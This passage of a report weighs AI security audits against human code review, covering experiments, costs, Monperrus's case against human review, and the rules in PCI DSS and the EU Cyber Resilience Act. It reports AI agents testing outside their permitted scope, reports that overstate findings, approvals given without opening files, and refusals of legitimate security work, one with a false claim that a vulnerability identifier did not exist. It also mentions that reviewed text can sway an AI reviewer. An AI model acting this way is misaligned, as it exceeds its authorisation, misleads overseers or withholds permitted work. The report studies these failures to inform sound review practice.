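| Only one finds | 180 | 162 | 90 |
| Both miss | 810 | 819 | 855 |

Even at a correlation of 0.5, 90 of the 145 defects on the combined list (62%) were each found by only one auditor. A reader who saw only that list might conclude that the auditors had very different abilities.

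In practice, models often miss many flaws. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on flaws like the clinic's missing ownership check. Mythos found 13.9% of them, and Claude Opus 5, the best of the models tested without extra tools, found 38.2%.

Chance could also explain the small overlap in Echo's counts, even if the models had the same strengths. If there were 288 equally difficult issues and each model found a random sixth of them, on average 100 issues would be found by only one model, 20 by exactly two, and 1.3 by all three. Echo's figures were 100, 20 and 1. This doesn't prove that the models searched at random.

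Multiple-choice questions also make models look more alike than a search for defects does, because every model answers the same question and chooses from the same few options. When models audit a large program, they decide which files to read and which attacks to consider, so they can report different defects simply because they looked in different places.

Echo would also have needed to run the same model several times to show that a second model adds something that repeating the first would not, since repeated scans with one model can differ too. If three Mythos scans had overlapped as little as the scans with three different models, a team would gain as much from repeating Mythos as from buying access to the others.

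Other companies report that different models find different problems. Cloudflare says that each model finds a different share of the bugs in the same program. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* reports that adding even a much smaller model widened the range of vulnerabilities found in two programs. But these reports have the same weakness, because adding another model's findings can never shorten the combined list, and a second run of the first model might also have widened the range.

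Song's October experiment did include repeated runs. Of the planted errors found by at least one of two reviews, both reviews found 52% when Claude did both, 59% when GPT-5.4 did both, and 46% when each model did one. This suggests that changing the model adds some variety, but much less than Echo's figures seem to imply.

For a particular defect, though, the choice of model can determine whether it is found. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test by the security company Vidoc on a known flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in all three of its runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. A team with only GPT-5.4 would probably have gained little by running it again.

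## How AI audits compare with human security reviewers

A team that expects another model to find little could ask a person to review the code instead. Human reviews are the natural standard for judging AI audits because people did all security reviews before AI auditors existed. But people miss many flaws, and how many they miss depends on their expertise and instructions.

### What a human security review consists of

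A reviewer first finds out what the system is for and which parts an attacker would care about most. *Security Code Review* (2019), a set of university lecture slides, warns that time is always limited and advises reviewers to form an overall picture quickly, use tools to find the easy problems, and concentrate on the most sensitive code. Their report should cover where a flaw is, how to fix it, how it affects the business, and how likely an attack is.

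Human reviewers also question the designers. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews with 12 industry experts, which found that many of the most effective ways to uncover security problems involve one person questioning another. At the dental clinic, such a conversation could reveal the unwritten rule about bills that an insurer has already paid.

| Part of the review | Example at the clinic | Do the comparisons below measure it? |
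|---|---|---|
| Understanding the purpose | Learning which bills staff may cancel | Barely |
| Questioning the designers | Asking who else might one day use `emailInvoice` | No |
| Reading the code | Following an invoice number from the browser to the file store | Yes, in the code review experiments |
| Testing | Signing in as one patient and requesting another's invoice | Yes, in the penetration tests |
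| Accepting or refusing a risk | Deciding whether to release the feature with a known weakness | No |

A person who does badly in a code review experiment might still prevent a serious flaw by asking the right question at the design stage, and none of these comparisons would show it.

### How many vulnerabilities people find

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. AI auditors show the same trade-off between recall and precision.

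Later experiments used larger groups and fewer defects. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 volunteers, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing staff holidays. Each person's version had one planted vulnerability. Of the 80 people whose version allowed an SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. The other version accepted a negative number, which a user could exploit, and only 14 of 66 people (21%) found that flaw.

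The researchers then told the volunteers that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Thirteen more people found the SQL injection and seven more found the negative number, but 60 of the 146 still missed theirs. Eight of the people who missed the negative number said they had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

In the 2022 experiment on the effect of instructions, the 150 participants reviewed a 160-line change with two vulnerabilities. The program wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

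| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, with a seven-item checklist written for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

One sentence about security multiplied people's odds of finding a vulnerability by eight, which Braz and colleagues describe as making them eight times more likely to find one. The share of people who found the logged passwords rose about fifteenfold, and the share who found the use of MD5 roughly tripled. The checklists did not reliably improve detection further, even though both included items that pointed to the two flaws.

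The result supports the idea behind an adversarial audit, at least for human reviewers, because people found more when they were told to look for attacks. It also means a comparison is unfair if only the model receives that instruction.

Security specialists would probably do better than these participants, most of whom were ordinary developers. Two security engineers tried the 2022 exercise while the researchers were preparing it, and each found both vulnerabilities. But everyday reviewers may pay even less attention to security than study volunteers do. Braz and colleagues cite an analysis of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

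People looking for security problems found 46% to 68% of them, close to the 57.5% recall of Airbnb's best AI auditor on pull requests. But the Airbnb auditor examined real changes to a large program, so these figures can't show whether people or models are better.

### AI agents and professionals on the same network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents try to break into a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They asked each professional to work at least ten hours for a flat $2,000. They also built ARTEMIS, a system that runs several AI agents against different targets at once, and scored what it found in its first ten hours.

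The best AI result came from a version of ARTEMIS that combined now-superseded models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nine of its 11 findings were real, and it came second overall on a score that gave more points for severe and technically difficult findings. If ranked only by the number of real findings, it would have come third, behind two professionals with 13 each.

A version of ARTEMIS running only on GPT-5 also submitted 11 findings, but only six were real. The ten professionals together submitted 71, of which 69 were real, so a much smaller share of their findings were false alarms. In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had sent it back to the login page.

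Each side also missed flaws the other found. Eight of the ten professionals found they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS had trouble using graphical pages, so it reported minor faults in the same system and moved on. But it broke into an old server the professionals had abandoned because their browsers refused to open its page. ARTEMIS used a text command that skipped the browser's security check.

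The researchers later gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, and it found each at least once. This suggests that it could carry out the attacks but often failed to recognise where one was possible.

The study included only ten professionals and one scored run of each version of ARTEMIS, so the ranking could easily change in a repeat. The setting was also artificial in some ways. The test was shorter than most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks, and the university's staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

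Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a newer test on a purpose-built network. They gave 20 people eight hours to work without AI, and gave an AI agent the same time to work alone. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made 22 valid findings, compared with an average of 5.6 for the people. However, it never got past the outer part of the network, while three of the people did. A tester can therefore make many findings without reaching the most valuable systems.

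Neither test closely resembles an audit before release. The testers had no source code or design document to review, and some of the university's weaknesses came from old equipment and poor passwords. The results are better evidence of how well people and agents can confirm an attack on a running system than of how well they can find a missing check in a pull request.

### Smart-contract audits

Smart contracts are closer to the software in an adversarial audit. They are programs on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money. Developers often pay for an audit of the source code before release because mistakes can be expensive and hard to reverse.

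*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested AI agents on smart contracts. Most versions of the agents caught familiar flaws, such as missing access controls and arithmetic mistakes, but they consistently missed flaws that depended on the rules of a particular financial system. The researchers recommend using agents for a first pass so that human auditors can concentrate on the harder flaws. The agents did better when people gave them specific information about the system, but each agent in the test worked alone and had only one attempt, so more guidance might have narrowed the gap with human auditors.

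*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) compared the findings of an AI auditor called Heimdallr with reports from public contests, in which people compete to find flaws in a smart contract. The human reports served as the answer key, so the comparison tested whether Heimdallr could find what human auditors had found, not how the two would perform in a direct contest. The researchers also checked by hand whether Heimdallr's findings that were not in the human reports were real.

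### People and models working together

Teams can use a human reviewer and a model together, a combination OpenAI tested in 2024 with its reviewer CriticGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* also compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each short piece of code, but CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs.

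Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote reviews about as complete as CriticGPT's own. Their reviews contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews by contractors working alone. They helped mostly by removing bad comments and less often by adding new ones.

OpenAI's researchers thought some people could surely outperform the models of the time. The contractors wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know a particular code library. A security specialist who knew the program might have added more to CriticGPT's list than they did.

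#### Whether reviewers stop looking for themselves

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found that giving people an AI review at the start has a disadvantage. In the experiment, 29 developers completed 72 reviews of small programs with planted quality problems, most of which were not vulnerabilities. The developers started some reviews from scratch and others from a review by GPT-4.

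The GPT-4 reviews identified an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked without them. The first group reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

The developers tended to focus on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned. Those working from scratch commented on 484 different lines across the experiment, while those who started from a GPT-4 review commented on 371. For the clinic, this could mean that a reviewer carefully checks an AI finding about the search page and never opens the code that emails invoices.

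Tufano and colleagues also wrote reviews that listed every planted problem, and told the developers that an AI had written them. The developers kept nearly all of these findings but did not save time. They took an average of 57 minutes with the complete review, 56 minutes with GPT-4's review and 42 minutes with no review, although the differences could be due to chance. They still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

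The researchers recommend that the person finish a review before seeing the model's findings. This would keep the person's search independent, and the model could still add to it. The experiment did not test this order, which would probably take longer than either review alone.

#### A newer experiment with security testers

Yu and colleagues found a much larger benefit from AI help. They compared the 20 people who worked without AI with another 20 of similar experience who used the same agent that had worked alone. Each person tested a separate copy of the same network.

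| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average valid findings per person | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| People who got into the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| People who tested something outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 matched pairs, the person with AI reported more valid findings and had a higher score. The agent on its own had failed to enter the internal network, so the people evidently also contributed. One tester kept going after the agent reported that it had no options left, and the agent then found a way in, while another tester stopped after a similar report.

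The people with AI searched less widely than their numbers suggest. Of the 13 who reached the internal network, 12 entered through the same application. Two of the three people who got in without AI used a network gateway that none of the AI-assisted testers exploited. Someone working without AI also got the highest individual score.

Some AI-written reports claimed more than the tests had shown. One described a suspected fault in a password-reset feature as an account takeover, although the tester had neither reset a password nor logged in. When another tester told the agent to say that the attack was incomplete, its report on the same fault was accurate.

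Testing outside the permitted area is less dangerous on a private copy of an unreleased program, but the copy might still connect to a live payment service or customer database. Yu and colleagues recommend technical limits on what an agent can reach, because human supervision did not keep agents within the permitted area.

#### Too much trust and too little

People can also misjudge a suggestion, good or bad, because it came from AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites an experiment with 76 people in which researchers rigged ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an outdated hashing method. Warnings did not stop people from relying too much on ChatGPT's advice.

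*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) found a bias against AI-written repairs. In the study, 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between repairs for vulnerabilities. They tended to abandon their first choice when they learned that an AI had written it, regardless of its technical merit. A team could avoid this bias by hiding who wrote a repair until the reviewer has judged it.

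Which bias appears may depend on the task. People in the first experiment were getting help with their own code, and in the second they were comparing finished repairs. Past experience with poor tools could also make reviewers sceptical. *Helpful or Harmful?* describes an earlier trial in which 17 professional developers used a vulnerability detector built on older models. Only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems.

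Developers may like AI reviews whether or not the reviews help find more defects. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two AI tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar. One wrote a review in advance, and the other answered developers' questions. Developers generally preferred the advance review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. However, the study by Tufano and colleagues suggests that a review supplied in advance can narrow the reviewer's search.

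### Why a list of known defects can favour either side

When researchers measure recall, the source of their list of real defects can determine which group appears to do better. In the counts from Yu and colleagues, for example, the people with AI found 104 distinct problems between them and the people without it found 62. Both groups found 46 of these problems.

| List of real problems | Recall with AI | Recall without AI |
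|---|---|---|
| The 62 that people without AI found | 74% | 100% |
| The 104 that people with AI found | 100% | 44% |
| All 120 that either group found | 87% | 52% |

A researcher who used only the list from the people without AI would also count 58 valid findings from the other group as false alarms. Many lists of known vulnerabilities have this weakness because they come from past human reviews. Checking extra findings by hand, as was done for Heimdallr, is a good remedy. Even the combined list leaves out anything that both groups missed, so all the recall figures in the table are probably too high.

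Defects that one person has already caught are likely to be ones that other people can catch. OpenAI used both planted bugs and natural ones that a contractor had previously noticed, and people typically found the natural ones easier to spot.

Tests that use planted bugs can be biased against AI reviewers. For its CriticGPT study, OpenAI asked contractors to plant bugs and check that an AI reviewer missed each one in at least one of three attempts. This deliberately made the bugs harder for AI reviewers, but CriticGPT still outperformed the contractors at finding them.

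Other choices favour the model. Its training data may include a published vulnerability used in the test, and in short exercises it doesn't have to find the right file in a large program. A time limit can also favour it, since an agent can read quickly and pursue several leads at once. A fairer comparison would use unreleased code, give both sides the same documents and instructions, and have specialists check every finding without knowing who reported it.

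### What a confirmed finding costs

Lin and colleagues report that ARTEMIS costs $18 an hour when it runs on GPT-5, compared with about $60 for a professional penetration tester. That version made six real findings. A different version came second, and it cost $59 an hour.

These prices also leave out the work of checking the findings. A fuller measure is:

*cost per confirmed finding = (cost of the search + number of findings × cost of checking one) ÷ number of confirmed findings*

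Suppose each finding takes two hours to check, at $60 an hour. This is near the low end of what curl's security team spent on a report. With ten hours of searching for each tester, the results from the university network would give these costs:

| Tester | Real findings out of those submitted | Search cost per real finding | Cost including checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | $30 | $250 |
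| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | $66 | $212 |
| Ten professionals at $60 an hour | 69 of 71 | $87 | $210 |
| Ten professionals at the $2,000 flat fee | 69 of 71 | $290 | $413 |

The search alone costs about a third as much with ARTEMIS and GPT-5 as with professionals at $60 an hour, but adding two hours of checking per finding makes the agent more expensive. The costs would be equal if checking took about 70 minutes per finding, so a team could still save money with the agent if its reports included attacks that were quick to repeat.

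A researcher watched the agents the whole time and could stop them, which added to their cost. At $60 an hour, ten hours of supervision would add $100 to the cost of each real finding from the GPT-5 version and $67 to each from the other version.

The professionals' 69 findings covered only 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Counting each vulnerability once would raise their cost per vulnerability from $210 to about $296. But ten runs of ARTEMIS would probably produce duplicates too, so removing duplicates doesn't clearly favour either side.

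AI help looks like better value in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. Each tester received about $150, and the model added only about 5% to that cost. The experts had to examine 411 possible findings from testers with AI and 139 from testers without it. They rejected about 26% of the findings from testers with AI and 19% of those from testers without it, in some cases because a claim repeated another finding or lacked evidence.

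Testers with AI gave the experts three times as many possible findings to check, but also produced nearly three times as many valid ones. The experts examined about 1.34 possible findings for every valid one from testers with AI, and 1.24 from testers without it. If each check took equally long, AI help would lower the cost per valid finding unless a single check cost more than a tester's pay for all eight hours.

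The experts may have taken longer to check the AI-assisted findings than the others, because they often had to piece together the evidence from several of the 2,250 files that the agents left behind. Yu and colleagues recommend that tools link each finding to the commands and results that support it.

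## Whether an AI audit can replace human security review

Checking an AI agent's findings can use up most of what its low hourly price saves, so a company would save far more by dropping the human reviewer altogether. In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology argues for something close to that. The paper draws on earlier research instead of a new experiment and covers code review in general, including security.

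The argument has four premises, although Monperrus arranges them differently:

1. AI auditors detect at least as many defects as people do.
2. Further auditors can cover what one auditor misses.
3. People can't read code as fast as AI writes it.
4. Nothing else that a reviewer contributes requires a person.

If all four are true, a human reviewer adds cost and delay but little safety. The paper opposes requiring human approval for every change, but Monperrus would still keep people for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

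### Whether auditors detect as much as people

Monperrus points to SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of the tasks in early tests, and by late 2025 the best agents solved more than 70%. But each task comes with a description of the problem, and a security reviewer has to find the problem first.

The evidence on reviewing itself is weaker. Monperrus claims that AI comments match those of trained reviewers, but relies on studies from 2022 and 2023, whose models are long outdated. Monperrus also claims that AI scanners outperform many manual security reviewers, citing a study by Lin, Jones and colleagues in which ten professionals attacked a live university network and did not review code. These claims may still be true, but the studies don't establish them.

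Monperrus also cites research at Microsoft suggesting that human code reviews rarely catch deep logical errors. That makes it easier for an AI auditor to match a colleague who glances over a change. The research is weaker evidence about how a specialist would perform when told to look for attacks, since that instruction alone greatly increased what people found in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

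A more serious objection is that an auditor may not know what the software is supposed to do, as with the clinic's unwritten rule about bills that an insurer has already paid. A colleague who has dealt with insurers might see the problem immediately.

Monperrus accepts this and keeps human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has received. This exception is hard to apply because an auditor that lacks a requirement usually has no sign that anything is missing, and so no reason to pass the change to a person.

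A person can help an AI audit by writing down the rules a system must always follow. Runtime Verification's *Design review* advertises a service in which an engineer spends at least a week writing these rules, called invariants, and AI tools then check the code against them. In the company's example, the tools report 47 doubtful findings without invariants and six real ones with them. The company calls the example illustrative, so these numbers are not measurements.

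Written rules would help an auditor with the cancelled bills, but someone who knows the business has to supply them, and that person doesn't have to be a security reviewer. An outside security specialist who has never worked in a clinic wouldn't know the rule either and would have to ask.

### Whether more auditors can cover the misses

Monperrus concedes that a person who is unsure about a change typically says so, whereas a model may silently approve it. To address this, the paper proposes running several independent agents, possibly on different models, and approving a change only if they all agree. It also proposes training agents to abstain when uncertain and to give confidence estimates that match how often they are right.

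Requiring agreement has a cost. Suppose three auditors each miss 40% of vulnerabilities and object to 10% of sound changes.

| | Errors unrelated | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that all three miss | 6.4% | 40% |
| Sound changes that at least one blocks | 27.1% | 10% |

Real auditors fall somewhere in between, because they miss some, but not all, of the same flaws. The more independent they are, the more sound changes they block in total. If the team sends every blocked change to a person, up to 27 of every 100 sound changes return to the queue the auditors were supposed to clear.

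Agreement between models is weak evidence. Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reported mistakes that the models made unanimously. Anyone who submits code may also be able to affect the verdict, because text in the reviewed material can influence an AI reviewer.

A team can make an auditor's doubts easier to see. The blog post *Ask your AI to refute you not to review you* (2026) recommends that an auditor mark any concern it has not settled as unresolved and name the missing information, the next check and the person responsible. If it finds no defect, it should list what it examined and what remains untested. For the clinic's refund button, the auditor could record that nobody has tried two refunds at the same moment, that the test needs a copy of the payment service, and that the billing developer will run it.

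This is one practitioner's advice, and it still relies on the model to recognize when it is uncertain. The audit log is a more objective signal. At Airbnb, Opus 4.7 approved some pull requests without opening any files, and a simple program could reject such approvals.

In *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), Benjamin Livshits of Imperial College London raises a broader objection to using AI to check AI-written code. He argues that a large program can run in far more ways than any audit can explore. Serious vulnerabilities often depend on rare conditions, such as an error that happens only under heavy load. An auditor with a fixed budget will miss many of them, so when an audit finds nothing, it often just hasn't tested the conditions that would expose a vulnerability.

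An attacker can spend months on one target and may have a stronger model than the defender. Livshits adds that code that withstands today's models may not withstand next year's.

A clean audit doesn't prove that software is safe, but that isn't a reason to prefer human reviewers, who can explore even fewer of a program's possible runs. Some of an attacker's advantages are also smaller before release, because the auditor has the source code and the design document and can crash a private copy repeatedly. The team can repeat the audit when stronger models appear, which would cost much more with human reviewers.

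### Whether people can keep up with the volume

Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, according to research that Monperrus cites, and the code's authors often wait more than a day for comments. AI increases this load. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* notes that a single agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon.

Monperrus predicts that reviewers under this pressure will approve a change because it looks right and its tests pass. AWS similarly warns of "consent fatigue", in which people approve by reflex. The prediction is plausible, but the source Monperrus cites for it dates from 2015, long before AI agents wrote code.

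Even if people can't read everything, they could still read some of it. Whether a human review is worthwhile after an AI audit depends on how often it prevents a vulnerability:

*hours per vulnerability prevented = hours per review ÷ (share of changes with a vulnerability × share of those the auditor misses × share of the misses that a person catches)*

Suppose a review takes half an hour, the auditor misses 40% of vulnerabilities, and a person catches a quarter of those misses.

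| Kind of change | Share with a vulnerability | Reviews per vulnerability prevented | Hours per vulnerability prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Payments and permissions | 1 in 10 | 100 | 50 |

If dealing with a vulnerability after release takes 100 hours, human review is worthwhile for the payment and permission code but not for routine changes. If there is a breach that takes 1,000 hours to deal with, human review is worthwhile for both.

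Monperrus says that the cost of human review already exceeds its benefit, but estimates neither. Monperrus also calls agent reviews deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same review. AWS, however, classes AI review as non-deterministic, which is consistent with Anthropic's warning about repeated scans.

### What else a reviewer contributes

Code review also spreads knowledge through a team. Monperrus argues that agents can do this by writing explanations and updating documentation with each change, but accepts that developers would lose some informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them. Security could also suffer, because developers who no longer read the code may find it harder to judge an auditor's findings.

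Another objection is that people are needed to judge whether a change fits the system's long-term architecture. Monperrus replies that reviewers of individual changes seldom do this anyway, and that design documents and separate architecture reviews are better places for it. This is a good reply for pull requests, but people would still have to review the architecture at an earlier stage.

Monperrus similarly assigns ethical questions to requirements planning and to monitoring after release. For example, a change that collects more data about patients may work perfectly and still breach their reasonable expectations of privacy. Planning can address this if the change is in the plan, but monitoring can only discover a breach after it has happened.

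#### Who accepts a risk

Suppose an auditor finds that an attacker could slowly guess patients' passwords on the clinic's website. A repair would take two weeks, and delaying the release until then would prevent patients from downloading the invoices they need for their insurers. The clinic could release the download feature now, delay it, or release it only to patients who use a second sign-in step.

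A model can estimate how likely an attack is and describe the options, perhaps better than anyone at the clinic. But the clinic and its patients would bear the harm, and the auditor can't compensate them or answer a regulator's questions. A person should make this decision because they have the authority to make it, not because they are better at finding defects, so a better model would not change who should decide.

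The person doesn't have to decide each case separately. A manager could set a rule that any critical finding stops a release and that developers may fix minor ones later. AWS recommends such thresholds, with documented approval for any exception. The software applies the rule, but the manager has accepted the remaining risk in advance.

*Ask your AI to refute you not to review you* recommends recording the status of a finding separately from the decision to release. Otherwise, a team under pressure may be tempted to call a real vulnerability a false alarm when it has actually decided to accept the risk.

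### Which decisions stayed with a person

After a month of running Refute-or-Promote, Agarwal sorted the human decisions in the work by how far AI could take them over.

| Decision | Agarwal's assessment |
|---|---|
| Overruling the agents when they wrongly reject a finding | Needs a person |
| Improving the method by writing new rules | Needs a person |
| Choosing the target and the parts to search | Partly automatable |
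| Supplying expert knowledge | Partly automatable |
| Deciding where to report a flaw and negotiating its severity | Partly automatable |
| Passing work between different model families | Partly automatable |
| Applying rules already written down | Fully automatable |

This is one person's judgement about one method in April 2026, and what agents can do without a human reviewer can change. Agarwal turned the failures on OpenSSL into 56 written rules, and about 30 of them worked unchanged on wolfSSL. Once Agarwal wrote a lesson down, agents could apply it without help.

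Agarwal also suggests an agent that argues for any finding the others have unanimously rejected. This agent might take over some of the overruling, but nobody has tested the idea.

An unattended audit also needs a plan for refusals. Agarwal's agents refused six of about 940 tasks, and all six were legitimate security work. In two of the refusals, the agent wrongly said that a vulnerability's official identifier did not exist. A refusal should count as an unfinished audit, so that a change can't pass because a model refused to examine it.

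### How AWS and GitHub divide the work

AWS recommends three layers of checks. Conventional scanners enforce fixed rules, such as a ban on passwords in the code. An AI reviewer, preferably using a different model from the one that wrote the code, then compares each pull request with its specification and looks for insecure patterns. People make the decisions that need judgement, including whether to merge.

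AWS places human approval after the security scans and again before the software goes live. Sensitive or unfamiliar changes should get a thorough review and a second reviewer, while routine ones can have a lighter check. AWS also wants people to spend their effort on the specification before any code exists, instead of reading every line afterwards.

AWS's advice on human review is not entirely consistent. It tells teams to require human approval on most pull requests but also warns against sending everything to a person. It says low-risk changes may qualify for fully automated approval "as tooling matures", but not how a team would know when the tooling has matured. It also says human review is no guarantee, because people miss things too.

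GitHub gives similar advice for reviewing AI-written code. Automated tests and static analysis come first, then a person checks whether the code solves the right problem and fits the project, bringing in teammates for complex or sensitive changes. GitHub suggests that an AI agent could check a draft before a person sees it. It also warns reviewers to look for tests that the model that wrote the code has deleted or skipped instead of fixing the code.

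Both companies sell AI coding tools and would benefit if customers trusted those tools to work with less supervision, yet both keep a person in the process. Neither cites an experiment showing that its way of dividing work between AI and people catches more vulnerabilities than another.

### What the rules require

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, would apply to the clinic's software if it handled patients' card details. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*, version 4.0.1 has been the only active version since the end of 2024.

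The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) has three relevant requirements:

| Requirement | What it demands | Does it demand a human code reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2.3 | A review of custom software before release, to find and correct potential vulnerabilities | No, the review may be manual, automated or both |
| 6.2.3.1 | For manual reviews, a knowledgeable reviewer who didn't write the code, plus management approval | Only if the company chooses manual review |
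| 6.5.1 | Documented approval by "authorized parties" of every change to a live system | No, but someone must approve the change |

A company can therefore meet the code-review requirement without having a person read the code. The standard requires the reviewer to be separate from the author only in manual reviews, so it doesn't explicitly require an AI auditor to be separate from the model that wrote the code.

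However, the standard's guidance says that approval of the change should come from "individuals with the appropriate authority and knowledge" to understand its effects. The requirement itself uses the broader word "parties", but a company that let a model give this approval would go against the guidance.

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), draft guidance from the US government's standards agency, NIST, also lets each organisation decide whether to have people read the code, use tools to analyse it, or do both.

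The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software, and places most duties on the manufacturer. The manufacturer is the "natural or legal person" who markets the product under its own name, even if somebody else developed it. A company that sold the clinic's invoice program to other clinics would be the manufacturer. The AI that wrote or audited the program could not be the manufacturer, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person.

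Under Article 13, the manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and take the results into account from planning to maintenance. It must also prepare technical documentation, have the product assessed for compliance with the law, and formally declare that it complies. After release, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

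Article 13 doesn't require a person to review the code. Its only explicit limit on automation is that users must be able to reach the manufacturer by means other than automated tools.

Manufacturers must also report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026), and the main security requirements apply from December 2027 (Stanislavova, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

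So neither PCI DSS nor Article 13 requires a human code reviewer. Both hold an organisation responsible for what it releases, whether a person or an AI reviewed the code. Legal accountability is a reason to make a person responsible for each release, but not a reason to have someone read every line.

### Preventing defects or proving their absence

Livshits would rather stop vulnerabilities from entering the code than search for them later. In constrained generation, the software that runs the author model rejects any output that breaks a fixed rule. For example, it could reject code that displays a visitor's text on a web page without first making the text harmless. The model can't ignore such a rule the way it can ignore an instruction in a prompt.

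Most language models write a program from beginning to end, so a half-written program may look unsafe only because the model has not yet written a necessary check. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which produce a rough version of the whole program and then refine it, so that a rule can apply to all the code at once.

Livshits notes that most repairs for vulnerabilities such as memory errors change only a line or two, which suggests that local rules could prevent many of them. The paper proposes such rules but does not test them. It cites earlier work in which extra training raised the share of secure programs from a small model, CodeGen-2.7B, from 59% to 92%. That training makes secure code more likely but does not guarantee it, and other researchers found that it can make programs work less well.

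The clinic's email button shows the limits of local rules. The fix is one word, `patientOwnsInvoice`, on one line, but the generator can enforce it only if someone has already stated that every address that delivers an invoice must check who owns the invoice.

#### What a proof needs from people

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule. A test tries some invoice numbers, whereas a proof covers all of them. For the clinic, the rule might be:

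*for every request r and every invoice i, if r delivers i, then the owner of i is the patient who sent r*

The new email button breaks this rule, so an attempt to prove that the rule holds would fail and expose the vulnerability. But the clinic's monthly billing job also breaks it, because the job sends invoices without a patient asking for them. Someone has to add an exception for the job, and perhaps another for staff. They must also decide whether a patient may send an invoice to any email address or only to the one on file.

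A proof can't cover what the rule leaves out. If the rule covered only downloads, the proof would succeed even though the email button still leaked invoices. Stolen passwords are another gap. A thief who signs in with a patient's password counts as that patient, so the rule holds while the thief reads the bills.

The human task therefore moves from reading the code to stating what the program must do. Livshits describes two systems that make this easier. With Astrogator, a user checks a short formal description written in a fairly natural style, and the tool compares it with what the code does. In a test on 1,260 programs, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. ARC uses language models to turn written policies into formal rules, with optional human guidance, and then checks statements against them.

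Livshits doubts that these systems suit people who build software by describing it to an AI and accepting whatever comes back. Such users would have to confirm the rules, and if they accept everything by habit, they will accept wrong rules too. They would also have to settle ambiguities and deal with the cases these systems could not decide, such as the 17% of correct programs that Astrogator did not verify.

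One sentence about who may receive an invoice is much easier to check than hundreds of lines of code. A billing manager could read the sentence and object that it leaves out insurers.

### Three kinds of replacement

An AI audit could replace a human reviewer on every change, on low-risk changes only, or at the final sign-off. Each premise matters more in some of these cases than in others.

| Where the audit replaces a person | What has to be true | Main difficulty |
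|---|---|---|
| Every change | Auditors match people on all kinds of defect, including those that depend on the system's purpose | Nobody has shown this, and some rules are unwritten |
| Low-risk changes | The vulnerabilities that auditors miss in these changes are rare or cheap to repair | Recognising a low-risk change |
| Final sign-off | A model can accept a risk on the organisation's behalf | The organisation remains answerable |

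The best argument for having nobody read any change is the volume of code, and the weakest is the AI auditor's ability to find vulnerabilities. A team that did this would have to write rules for everything the auditor can't infer and keep them up to date. Monperrus doesn't propose removing human review entirely.

The case for replacing human review is much stronger for low-risk changes, where human review may take hundreds of hours for each vulnerability it prevents. Monperrus would let agents approve incremental features, bug fixes, updates to outside components and cleanup of existing code. But the clinic's email button is an incremental feature that adds only one line, so under this rule it would go live without a person seeing it unless an auditor caught the flaw.

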